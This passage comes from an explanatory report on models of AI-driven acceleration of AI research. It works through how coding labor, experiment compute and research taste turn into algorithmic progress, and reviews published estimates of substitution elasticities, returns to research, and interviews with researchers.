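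1. As in Davidson's 2023 framework, a CES formula combines the tasks that AI does with those left to people. Here it covers only coding tasks, with ρ = −2. If AI does a share f at almost no cost, coding labor grows by a factor of (1 − f)^(−1.5). That is 2.8x when AI does half of the tasks and 32x when it does 90%.
2. Coding labor is raised to the power λ = 0.5, for crowding.
3. Experiment compute is raised to the power 0.65, so ten times the chips count as 4.5 times.
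4. Another CES formula, with ρ = −0.155, combines the results of steps 2 and 3 into experiment throughput.
5. Throughput multiplied by research taste gives research effort, R.
6. Algorithmic efficiency, A, then grows at a rate proportional to R × A^(−β).

Better algorithms and bigger training runs produce more capable AI, which does more of the coding and has better research taste, and the cycle repeats.

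The order of the steps makes a big difference. In the growth economics equation, λ applies to all research effort. Here it applies only to coding labor, before the formula brings in compute, and the limit from scarce chips applies after that. Neither step reduces a gain in taste, because taste multiplies their result.

The developers estimated with 90% confidence that the maximum progress multiplier from unlimited coding labor was between 2x and 201x. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 20x, which implies a compute weight, α, of about 0.63 when ρ is −0.155. They also thought that AI had multiplied coding labor by about 1.8 at the start of 2026. With this α, the equations convert that to a progress multiplier of 1.11x, close to Lifland's own figure of 1.1x.

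### Ten times the coding labor

Suppose coding labor rises tenfold overnight, with the same chips and the same taste.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding labor | AI does about 78% of coding tasks | 10x |
| After crowding | 10^0.5 | 3.2x |
| Experiment compute | Unchanged | 1x |
| Experiment throughput | [0.63 + 0.37 × 3.2^(−0.155)]^(1/−0.155) | 1.5x |
| Research taste | Unchanged | 1x |
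| Research effort | 1.5 × 1 | 1.5x |
| Algorithmic progress, at once | Same as research effort | 1.5x |

A tenfold labor multiplier for coding thus makes algorithms improve about 1.5x as fast. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, overall progress is only 1.25x as fast. The gain also fades as algorithms improve. At Lifland's central value for β, 0.315, algorithmic progress would return to its old rate once algorithms were 3.6 times as efficient, if labor, chips and taste all stayed at their new levels.

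Crowding and scarce chips both contribute to the small result. Without crowding, ten times the coding labor would make progress 2.1x as fast. Ten times the experiment compute, with the same coders, would make it 2.5x as fast, even after the discount in step 3. The table below also shows the results with equal weights on labor and compute.

| Coding labor multiplied by | Progress multiplier, α = 0.63 | Progress multiplier, α = 0.5 |
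|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 10 | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 100 | 2.1x | 2.9x |
| 10,000 | 3.9x | 6.7x |
| Unlimited | 20x | 88x |

Because the ceiling is so far away, most of the loss at a tenfold labor multiplier comes from the square root that accounts for crowding and from the small weight on labor.

The 10,000 row allows a rough comparison with the April 2025 forecast. The square root reduces 10,000 times the coding labor to an effective 100x, the speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for a superhuman coder. The equations then give 3.9x, not far below their guess of 5x. The two models differ much more on the period before the superhuman coder.

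A similar square root appears in an analysis by METR (2026) of how much AI raises researchers' output. If researchers spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, with no gain in anything else, their output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.8x. METR likens its formula to the one that the AI Futures Project uses for labor and compute, but METR's exponent is the share of time that researchers spend on code, and its result measures their output. In the AI Futures Model, eight times the coding labor also becomes 2.8x after crowding, but only 1.4x after accounting for chips. Treating METR's 2.8x as a progress multiplier would therefore overstate the gain.

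### Why research taste matters so much

A 1.5x improvement in research taste makes progress 1.5x as fast, the same speedup as a tenfold increase in coding labor. The developers estimate that differences in taste of this size are common among human researchers. They assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so each standard deviation corresponds to about 1.5x.

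If every researcher in a company had taste at that top level, progress would be about 3.4x as fast as with the usual mix of taste. A company that relied on coding alone would need more than 3,000 times the labor to progress as fast.

In the model, a company's research taste is the average over its researchers, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, beginning with the worst. The average therefore rises slowly while AI is below the human median and much faster as AI overtakes the better half. AI's own taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles.

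Once AI does all the research, better research taste produces better algorithms, which produce still better taste. This loop alone can keep progress accelerating only if taste improves enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's central values, each doubling of effective compute improves taste by a factor of 2^0.248, or 1.19, while harder ideas slow progress by a factor of 2^0.315, or 1.24. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings get shorter. With the parameters of the April 2025 forecast, each doubling took only 64–78% as long as the last.

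Growing compute and further gains in coding can still make up the difference. In the simulations, the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence is 26% within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland's estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. He points to effects the model leaves out, such as AI speeding up chip production and a shift towards research that needs fewer experiments.

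### What a more careful conversion changed

The new equations pushed the developers' forecasts much later. With Lifland's central parameters, the forecast date for the superhuman coder is December 2031 in the AI Futures Model, compared with January 2027 in an earlier model based on time horizons (the length of task that AI can complete).

Lifland and his colleagues attribute about two of those five years to AI speeding up research less before that milestone than they had previously estimated. The earlier model had treated a lasting doubling of research speed as if ideas never got harder to find. It also made AI's contribution grow too quickly between the present and the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. Another year came from including experiment compute, which the earlier model had left out. About three of the five years therefore came from a better conversion of labor into progress.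 The remaining two came from slower projected growth in chips and staff and from updated estimates of other parameters.

As Lifland recalls, the *AI 2027* scenario had AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 1.5x in early 2026, whereas his median estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.1x. Four researchers at leading AI companies told the team in late 2024 that AI was speeding up their whole company's research by 1.1–1.2x, so the scenario required a faster rise than is likely under the new model.

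### Criticisms and replies

Kwa objected that the model has 33 parameters and that one of them, which sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the one before, can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He also doubted that a time horizon of several years has a clear meaning, or that anyone knows how time horizons relate to speed-ups in real research. A developer replied that the model uses time horizons only to set how much effective compute it takes to automate coding fully, and that the team would have liked to estimate this in several ways but ran out of time. A few of the 33 parameters have most of the influence on the results.

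Kwa then built a version with eight parameters, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It leaves out time horizons, separate research taste, and substitution between research tasks, and it combines labor and compute in Cobb-Douglas form. His parameter ranges imply that ten times the research labor makes progress 1.2x to 2.2x as fast, a range that includes the larger model's 1.5x. He concluded that the larger model's conclusions were fairly robust to simplification. This only partly confirms the larger model, because he took many of his parameter values from existing models, including that one.

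METR's note also explains that the developers avoided Cobb-Douglas because it implies that unlimited compute with a fixed number of people would produce unlimited progress, which Lifland thought implausible. Kwa found this less absurd, and said the ratio of compute to labor changes by only 10–100x over the period, too little for the choice to matter. He is clearly right for a tenfold rise in coding labor, since Cobb-Douglas also gives 1.5x.

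In his sensitivity analysis, the weight on labor hardly affects when AI can do 99% of AI research, because labor and compute both grow fast. The date depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how readily better AI leads to more automation. But the weight on labor matters a great deal for converting one company's labor multiplier into a rate of algorithmic progress today, when its stock of chips is nearly fixed.

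The treatment of taste is more open to criticism. Averaging over researchers probably understates the influence of the best ones, because they set the direction for everyone else. The developers planned to replace the simple average but did not get to it. Kwa also questioned the formula's implication that someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times better. The developers answered that the model limits taste, and that a survey of 12 people suggested the pattern holds within the human range. The survey gives no evidence about taste beyond the human range, where the model's fastest takeoffs happen.

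Another reader pointed out that researchers acquire taste from experiments, and that it goes out of date as the field moves to larger models and new kinds of data. AI that has read every textbook would start with good taste but would have to run experiments to keep it current. In that case, scarce chips would limit taste as well as throughput, and the advantage of escaping the compute limit would shrink. The model ties the growth of taste to effective compute and does not include this limit.

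### Coding uplift as an anchor

The forecasts moved again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. One reason for the change was a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements.

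The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the forecasts only slightly but changed the evidence behind them. The original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The developers now also use revenue and coding uplift (the labor multiplier for coding), and they give uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo had said in December that he would prefer to extrapolate uplift if good studies of it came out every six months or so.

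Uplift already had a smaller role in the December model. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve, which the developers set to reach full automation at the effective compute they estimate for an Automated Coder and to match their estimate of current uplift at present. Under the formula in step 1, an uplift of 1.8x means that AI does about 32% of coding tasks, while 1.3x would mean 16% and 3x would mean 52%.

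Uplift is closer than a time horizon to the quantity the model needs, because it measures how much more work people get done with AI rather than how long a task AI can complete in a test. But most uplift estimates are still users' own judgments. If users overrate their gains, the error now affects both today's progress multiplier and the predicted date of full coding automation.

Revenue is easier to observe, but one reader of the AI Futures Project's update trusted it least of the three. He thought much of the AI revenue in 2026 came from corporate pilot projects and deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so revenue could keep rising without AI becoming more useful for research.

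In November 2026, the AI Futures Project revised the August forecasts in another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

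## Estimates from historical data on AI research

Most parameter values in these models come from other industries or from researchers' guesses. Records from AI companies and the wider research field give a more direct check on two of them, the elasticity of substitution and the returns to research, but much of the data is secret or rough, and the estimates differ widely.

### How prices reveal substitution

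Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, from the choices of AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method relies on changes in relative prices. Chips became much cheaper per calculation over the decade, and pay did not. A company that can easily replace labor with compute would respond by buying far more compute per employee. A company that can't would buy about as much per employee as before and enjoy the savings. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, the CES formula implies

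ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a σ of 0.5 means that compute per employee rises 3.2-fold, and a σ of 2 means that it rises a hundredfold. Each company gets its own constant, so a company that has always used a lot of compute does not distort the slope.

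Whitfill and Wu had to assemble most of the inputs themselves. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and do not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is based on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's public estimates.

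The data on research compute are the weakest. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, labor and compute would be easy substitutes. With equal weights on the two and compute held fixed, ten times the labor would produce 4.6 times the research effort.

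### The cost of a frontier experiment

The second version of the estimate replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. σ cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

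The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If a chip-hour becomes half as expensive and the largest training runs grow tenfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies shifted their research budgets from wages towards compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they must have bought enough extra compute to raise its share of the budget, which implies that labor and compute are easy substitutes. If experiments were getting more expensive, the shift implies that labor and experiments are complements, because companies spent more on experiments when they could not easily replace them with labor.

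The complementary result depends heavily on the assumed ratio of one third. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same in every year of the data. The regression therefore contains no case in which a company ran more or fewer experiments and adjusted its staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

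The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. A different but constant ratio would leave the slope unchanged, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both versions could be wrong.

Neither main estimate is very stable, as the paper's own checks show. Standard errors are in brackets.

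| Version of the data | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

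Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the right-hand column. But in the left-hand column, the estimate from 2020 onwards is within one standard error of 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements, and the estimate with recalculated prices is below 1. A σ of 0.89 would mean that ten times the labor produces 2.9 times the effort instead of 4.6 times.

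### Objections and replies

Readers of an early version that Whitfill and Wu posted online objected, among other things, that the price of compute had fallen faster than rental rates. If better algorithms let a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same chips, each experiment costs half as much. The two agreed that, on this view, their baseline estimate was too high, because companies had been responding to a larger fall in price than Whitfill and Wu had measured.

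The same argument weakens the compute-bottleneck objection. If better software increases both the number of experiments and the supply of AI labor, progress can accelerate even when experiments and labor are complements, provided that the returns to research are high enough for both. Whitfill said this changed his view. The argument doesn't apply directly to near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms don't increase their number. A laboratory could avoid this limit by ceasing to train more capable models and instead studying models of a fixed ability with less and less compute.

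Another reader checked the compute figures against OpenAI's spending. Whitfill and Wu's method implies that OpenAI's research compute cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu answered that the missing compute would not bias σ as long as its share was unrelated to relative prices, but conceded that the gap should make people less confident in the estimates. Their statistical argument is correct, but that condition may not hold. Companies may well have kept more of their compute out of published models as they grew, and relative prices were changing over the same years.

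A third objection was that companies may not choose the cheapest mix of labor and compute. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If so, the company should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute, but the reader thought it spent only 0.28 times as much, a ninefold mismatch. The authors replied that their best figures were for OpenAI in 2024, which spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. That ratio of 0.7 would still leave a mismatch of three to four times. They accepted that bulk discounts on chips and the costs of hiring quickly could bias their result.

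The estimates also treat all staff as equally able and fast, so Davidson's point that smarter and faster workers would hit compute limits later than additional workers applies here too. Whitfill agreed that this was a limitation.

In the early version, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the frontier-experiments estimate. They argued that if total compute had been the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the slope. They also noted that this argument was far from airtight, because adding a variable can make a wrong model worse. In the later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, do not choose between the two estimates and call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the estimates are compatible with anything from no gain to a 4.6-fold gain in research effort from ten times the labor.

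### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers have estimated r, the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort, for several fields, using different measures of effort.

Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates of r lists 0.83 for computer chess, from Erdil and colleagues (2024). It also lists 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, both from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill.

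Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, starts from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision, with effort measured by the number of researchers in the field. Like Davidson and Houlden, who start from the same figure, Eth and Davidson raise it to account for improvements made after training and for new capabilities, each of which might double r. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4.

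| What the estimate covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, earlier Epoch estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software in general, Forethought | – | 1–4 |
| The same with a fixed stock of chips, Forethought | – | 0.5–2 |

Eth and Davidson also looked at less similar fields. Epoch AI's central estimates of r were 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing AI, 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimization method. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of about 4. They advise particular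 caution with that figure.

Every range except the one for chess extends well above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress in the simplest model. However, most of these estimates divide progress by growth in the number of researchers, who also had far more chips every year. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. Eth and Davidson adjust for this by roughly halving their range to 0.5–2 for a fixed stock of chips, though the size of the cut is a judgment.

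Growth in hardware may also have created easy discoveries that would not have appeared with a fixed stock of chips. Each time training runs grew, researchers could look for methods that were not worth trying at smaller scales. Eth and Davidson suggest that returns could fall more steeply once the supply of these easy discoveries ends.

Ho and Whitfill also distrust the measures of research effort. Counts of papers in one field miss ideas from other fields and discoveries that pass from universities to companies. Counts of one company's staff and chips miss the outside research that the company uses. These staff and chip counts could overstate or understate the growth in research effort, depending on whether outside research grew slower or faster than the company's own.

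### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 3x a year for pretraining to about 10x a year for the whole process of building a model, and each has a wide uncertainty interval. The pretraining figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. An estimate of 3.5x a year for the whole process has an interval of about 2x to 37x.

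The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends more on the cost of running a model than on the cost of training it. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the test and the score. Much of that decline comes from cheaper chips, lower profit margins and companies spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. Tadepalli relies on an estimate of 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. This estimate removes the effect of better hardware and is based on openly available models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

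Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the scale of frontier training runs. The innovations they studied account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Methods that work better at large scale contributed a factor of 2,700, or about nine tenths of the gain measured in doublings. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only about 2.6x over the eleven years.

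Cunningham and colleagues take the gap they cite, between 2.5x a year at frontier scale and 1.5x at small scale, from the same work. These results strengthen Josephson's conclusion from his smaller experiments. The extrapolation is a weak point, though, because the team could not retrain all the designs at the largest scale. If the finding holds, a laboratory whose supply of chips stopped growing would have to rely on the slower progress seen at small scale, unless researchers found efficient small-scale methods that nobody had needed before.

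### Staff, chips and the choice of denominator

Research effort is also hard to measure. Total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI's grew about 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI estimates that Cunningham and colleagues report. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew only about 23% a year. With 3x yearly algorithmic progress, counting OpenAI's staff gives an r of 1.3, and counting the whole sector gives 5.3. Neither count is clearly right, because a laboratory benefits from outside research but not from all of it equally.

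Including experiment compute in research effort lowers r. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds and staff a weight of one third. With compute growing 3.7x a year and staff 2.3x, research effort grows about 3.2x a year. The table below estimates r from five published rates of progress, with and without compute in research effort. Its last column multiplies r by labor's one-third weight. In the Cobb-Douglas case, this product has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

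| Algorithmic progress per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | Returns to labor with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small scale) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2.5x (pretraining, frontier scale) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3.5x (whole process) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10x (whole process) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Every value in the table's last column is below 1, but this is not decisive evidence against acceleration. The calculation leaves out new capabilities, gives compute a large weight, and assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute that experiments need. Davidson and Houlden give labor a weight of one half, include gains in capability, and reach a median of 1.2.

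The weight on compute is uncertain even for OpenAI. Its $700 million in salaries and $1 billion in research compute imply a weight of 0.59. But the reported one-to-three ratio of research to training compute implies another $3 billion labeled as training. If 90% of the $4 billion total went to experiments, the weight rises to 0.84. The weight could also be lower. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is only 40% of what AI companies pay their staff. If the $700 million leaves out stock and other pay, labor cost about $1.75 billion, and the weight could be as low as 0.36.

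Under Cobb-Douglas, ten times the labor multiplies research effort by 4.3 at the lowest of these weights and by 1.5 at the highest. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, but an AI company could mostly settle the question by publishing what it spends on research staff and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the chips that run AI research assistants.

### Two conditions for acceleration

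In Tadepalli's model, AI must both take over more research tasks and become cheaper to run on them, so the model needs two estimates of returns instead of one. Each is a ratio of growth rates, and both must exceed 1 for software progress to sustain its own acceleration.

The efficiency returns are simpler to estimate. Tadepalli's weighted average puts efficiency growth at about 2.5x a year, with half the weight on the GPQA Diamond estimate of running costs and a sixth on each of three estimates of training efficiency. Research staff have grown about 2.4x a year. Dividing the natural logarithms of these growth factors gives returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

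The figures behind the average differ widely. Running costs alone would give 1.36, while Gundlach and colleagues' measure of scale-independent progress would give 0.1. The time periods also differ, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the running-cost figures cover April 2024 to November 2025.

To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli had to work out how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. He started with METR's time horizon for AI models, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs.

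He then used data on how long METR's test tasks take people to estimate what share of research work AI can do as its time horizon grows. In his fit, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Because research tasks complement one another, the limit human work places on research rises faster than the human share falls. With a σ of 0.61 between tasks, better software raises that limit about twentyfold a year. Dividing the limit's growth by the growth in staff gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

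This margin depends on little data, although it looks comfortable. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. When Tadepalli fitted the same curve to tasks longer than one hour, he found a much slower rate of automation, which would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. The σ of 0.61 is GATE's value for the whole economy, and no one has estimated it for AI and human researchers. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

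Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Only capability | 37% |
| Only efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the share depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint, with the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the other five inputs exactly would together remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

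Tadepalli's model does not include experiment compute, which enters the calculation only as the upper end of the range for research effort. Using that end as the central value would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. The model also treats AI with better research taste than any person as merely cheaper AI, so it leaves out the main source of acceleration in the AI Futures Model.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and find less support for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point made AI research and development at least 15% more productive, but roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9% and rising. This estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps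 them, so the true figure is lower if the engineers exaggerate.

### Missing evidence on λ and extreme ratios

None of these estimates separates λ from β, so the immediate speed-up from extra research effort would be unknown even if r were known exactly. Whitfill and Wu list λ among the parameters they hope to estimate next, but it is hard to estimate from records in which staff and chips grow smoothly.

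The records also cover a limited range of labor-to-compute ratios, and how far a labor multiplier goes beyond that range depends on what counts as compute. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates imply that compute per employee has risen about 1.6x a year. If a laboratory suddenly had ten times the labor and the same compute, its compute per researcher would fall to the level of about five years earlier, which is still within the period that Whitfill and Wu studied. With a 900-fold multiplier, the starting point of Forethought's simulation, it would fall to the level of about fourteen years earlier, before any of the four companies existed in its present form.

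If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, even a tenfold multiplier goes beyond past experience. The number of these experiments has stayed roughly level while staff have multiplied, so laboratories already have more researchers per experiment than ever before. Ten times the labor would raise that ratio to a level that ordinary hiring would take almost three more years to reach.

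## What researchers and forecasters expect from more labor

No laboratory has ever gained hundreds of times more researchers without gaining chips, so there is no historical record of what would happen. Some forecasters have instead asked AI researchers, who know from their own projects how much time they spend waiting for chips, thinking and coding. Others have used thought experiments or collected probabilities. All of these answers are guesses, but they are the only evidence available for very large multipliers.

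### Five researchers and 900 times the labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the March 2024 interviews on which Davidson and Houlden, and later Kokotajlo and Lifland, relied. The five interviewees were all current or former employees of leading AI companies. They considered the same 900-fold rise in labor as Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with 30 copies of every employee thinking 30 times as fast. In the interviews, however, the company's compute kept growing at the usual rate, and it had extra chips to run the copies. The interviewees estimated how long the company would take to make progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years.

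Forethought summarizes the answers as a speed-up of 2x to 20x. The table uses the shortest period for which each researcher gave a figure. The exponent is ln(speed-up)/ln(900), the power of 900 that equals the speed-up. The question was about all AI progress, so the last two columns convert the answers to algorithmic progress, assuming algorithms account for half of the total.

| Researcher | Normal progress and time needed with the copies | Overall speed-up | Exponent | Algorithmic speed-up | Exponent |
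|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 | 1.5x | 0.06 | 2x | 0.10 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x | 0.18 | 5.7x | 0.25 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x | 0.44 | 39x | 0.54 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 | 10x | 0.34 | 19x | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 | 3x | 0.16 | 5x | 0.24 |
| Geometric mean | | 5.0x | 0.24 | 8.4x | 0.31 |

The exponent reflects both crowding and the shortage of chips. Davidson and Houlden's median values, a λ of 0.6 and a weight of one half on labor, give an exponent of 0.3, almost the same as the researchers' mean. But their formula applies λ only to the 30 copies and not to the extra thinking speed, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. With that formula, the researchers' mean implies a λ of about 0.25 if labor has a weight of one half, and about 0.9 if it has a weight of one third. The interviews so give a rough figure for the two effects combined but can't separate them.

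Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to fade. Three years of progress would take about four months, but ten years would take three or four years, so the last seven years of progress would come only about twice as fast as normal. Depletion would produce this pattern. Researcher 1 expected the speed-up to grow, from 1.5x over three years of progress to 3x over thirty. The scenario doesn't specify whether the copies improve as AI does, so the two may have been imagining different companies.

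Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that jobs were already queuing for chips. Another could list many things to improve, such as the architecture, the data and the numerical precision of training, but said that testing any of them would still take compute.

They disagreed much more about how much the copies could speed up experiments with the same chips. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5%, while researcher 3 thought it would speed it up tenfold. Estimates of the speedup from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. Part of that gap may come from different definitions of "bug", since one researcher included experiments that answer a misguided question. Large runs lose little time to ordinary coding errors, because teams usually fix those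 at small scale first. Some work also needs few chips, including fine-tuning and writing better software around finished models.

Forethought found the five researchers through personal contacts and thinks they mostly represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interview script also put the question about bottlenecks before the one about overall pace, which may have lowered their estimates. One was glad to hear that people expected a compute bottleneck, because a software-only singularity "just sounds terrifying". The remark suggests that this researcher knew what others had said.

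A larger set of interviews supports the emphasis on compute but contains no estimates of the speed-up. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Participants raised compute as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who raised compute saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some participants said company staff had watched progress up close. Others noted that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. All five of the researchers Forethought interviewed had worked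 at such companies.

### Reasoning from slower companies

Losing labor may be easier to imagine than gaining 900 times as much. A thought experiment among AI forecasters compares three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by an Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
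| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that hired fast | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do fifty years of work in one year. SlowCorp is about as far below NormalCorp as AutomatedCorp is above it. The forecaster who devised the comparison guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. If losing that much labor makes research at least ten times slower, gaining at least as much should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20x. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labor, so a 20x speedup implies an exponent of 0.38, and 10x implies 0.29. Part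 of this gain comes from better researchers, so the exponent for extra labor alone would be lower.

The inference depends on the assumption that today's balance of labor and compute is not special, which Greenblatt also argued using his example of slow-thinking aliens. Without that assumption, the same intuition about SlowCorp is compatible with a much smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. The next table uses the CES formula with equal weights at NormalCorp and a λ of 0.6 on headcount, and does not account for differences in ability.

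| ρ between labor and compute | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11x | 23x |
| −0.2 | 20x | 9x |
| −0.4 | 32x | 4.6x |

Someone who is sure that SlowCorp would be at least ten times slower can still hold any of these three views, because with a negative ρ, losing labor slows progress more than adding labor speeds it up. A supporter must also argue that it would be a coincidence for the balance point to fall today, given that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012.

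One critic thought SlowCorp would fail for a reason that has little to do with the value of labor. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only one week, which is too short even for a normal pretraining run. Today's research methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had SlowCorp's ratio would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated far more of its search. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much. This is a good reason not to draw a precise number from the comparison. It also suggests that AutomatedCorp would gain less in its first months than after it had redesigned its research.

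The critic also objected that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and so preferred an estimate of 10x to 20x. The forecaster replied that even with a λ of 0.4, about the harshest crowding penalty he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to having the original number work about five times as fast. AutomatedCorp's staff would also think 50 times as fast.

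### Whether small experiments teach enough

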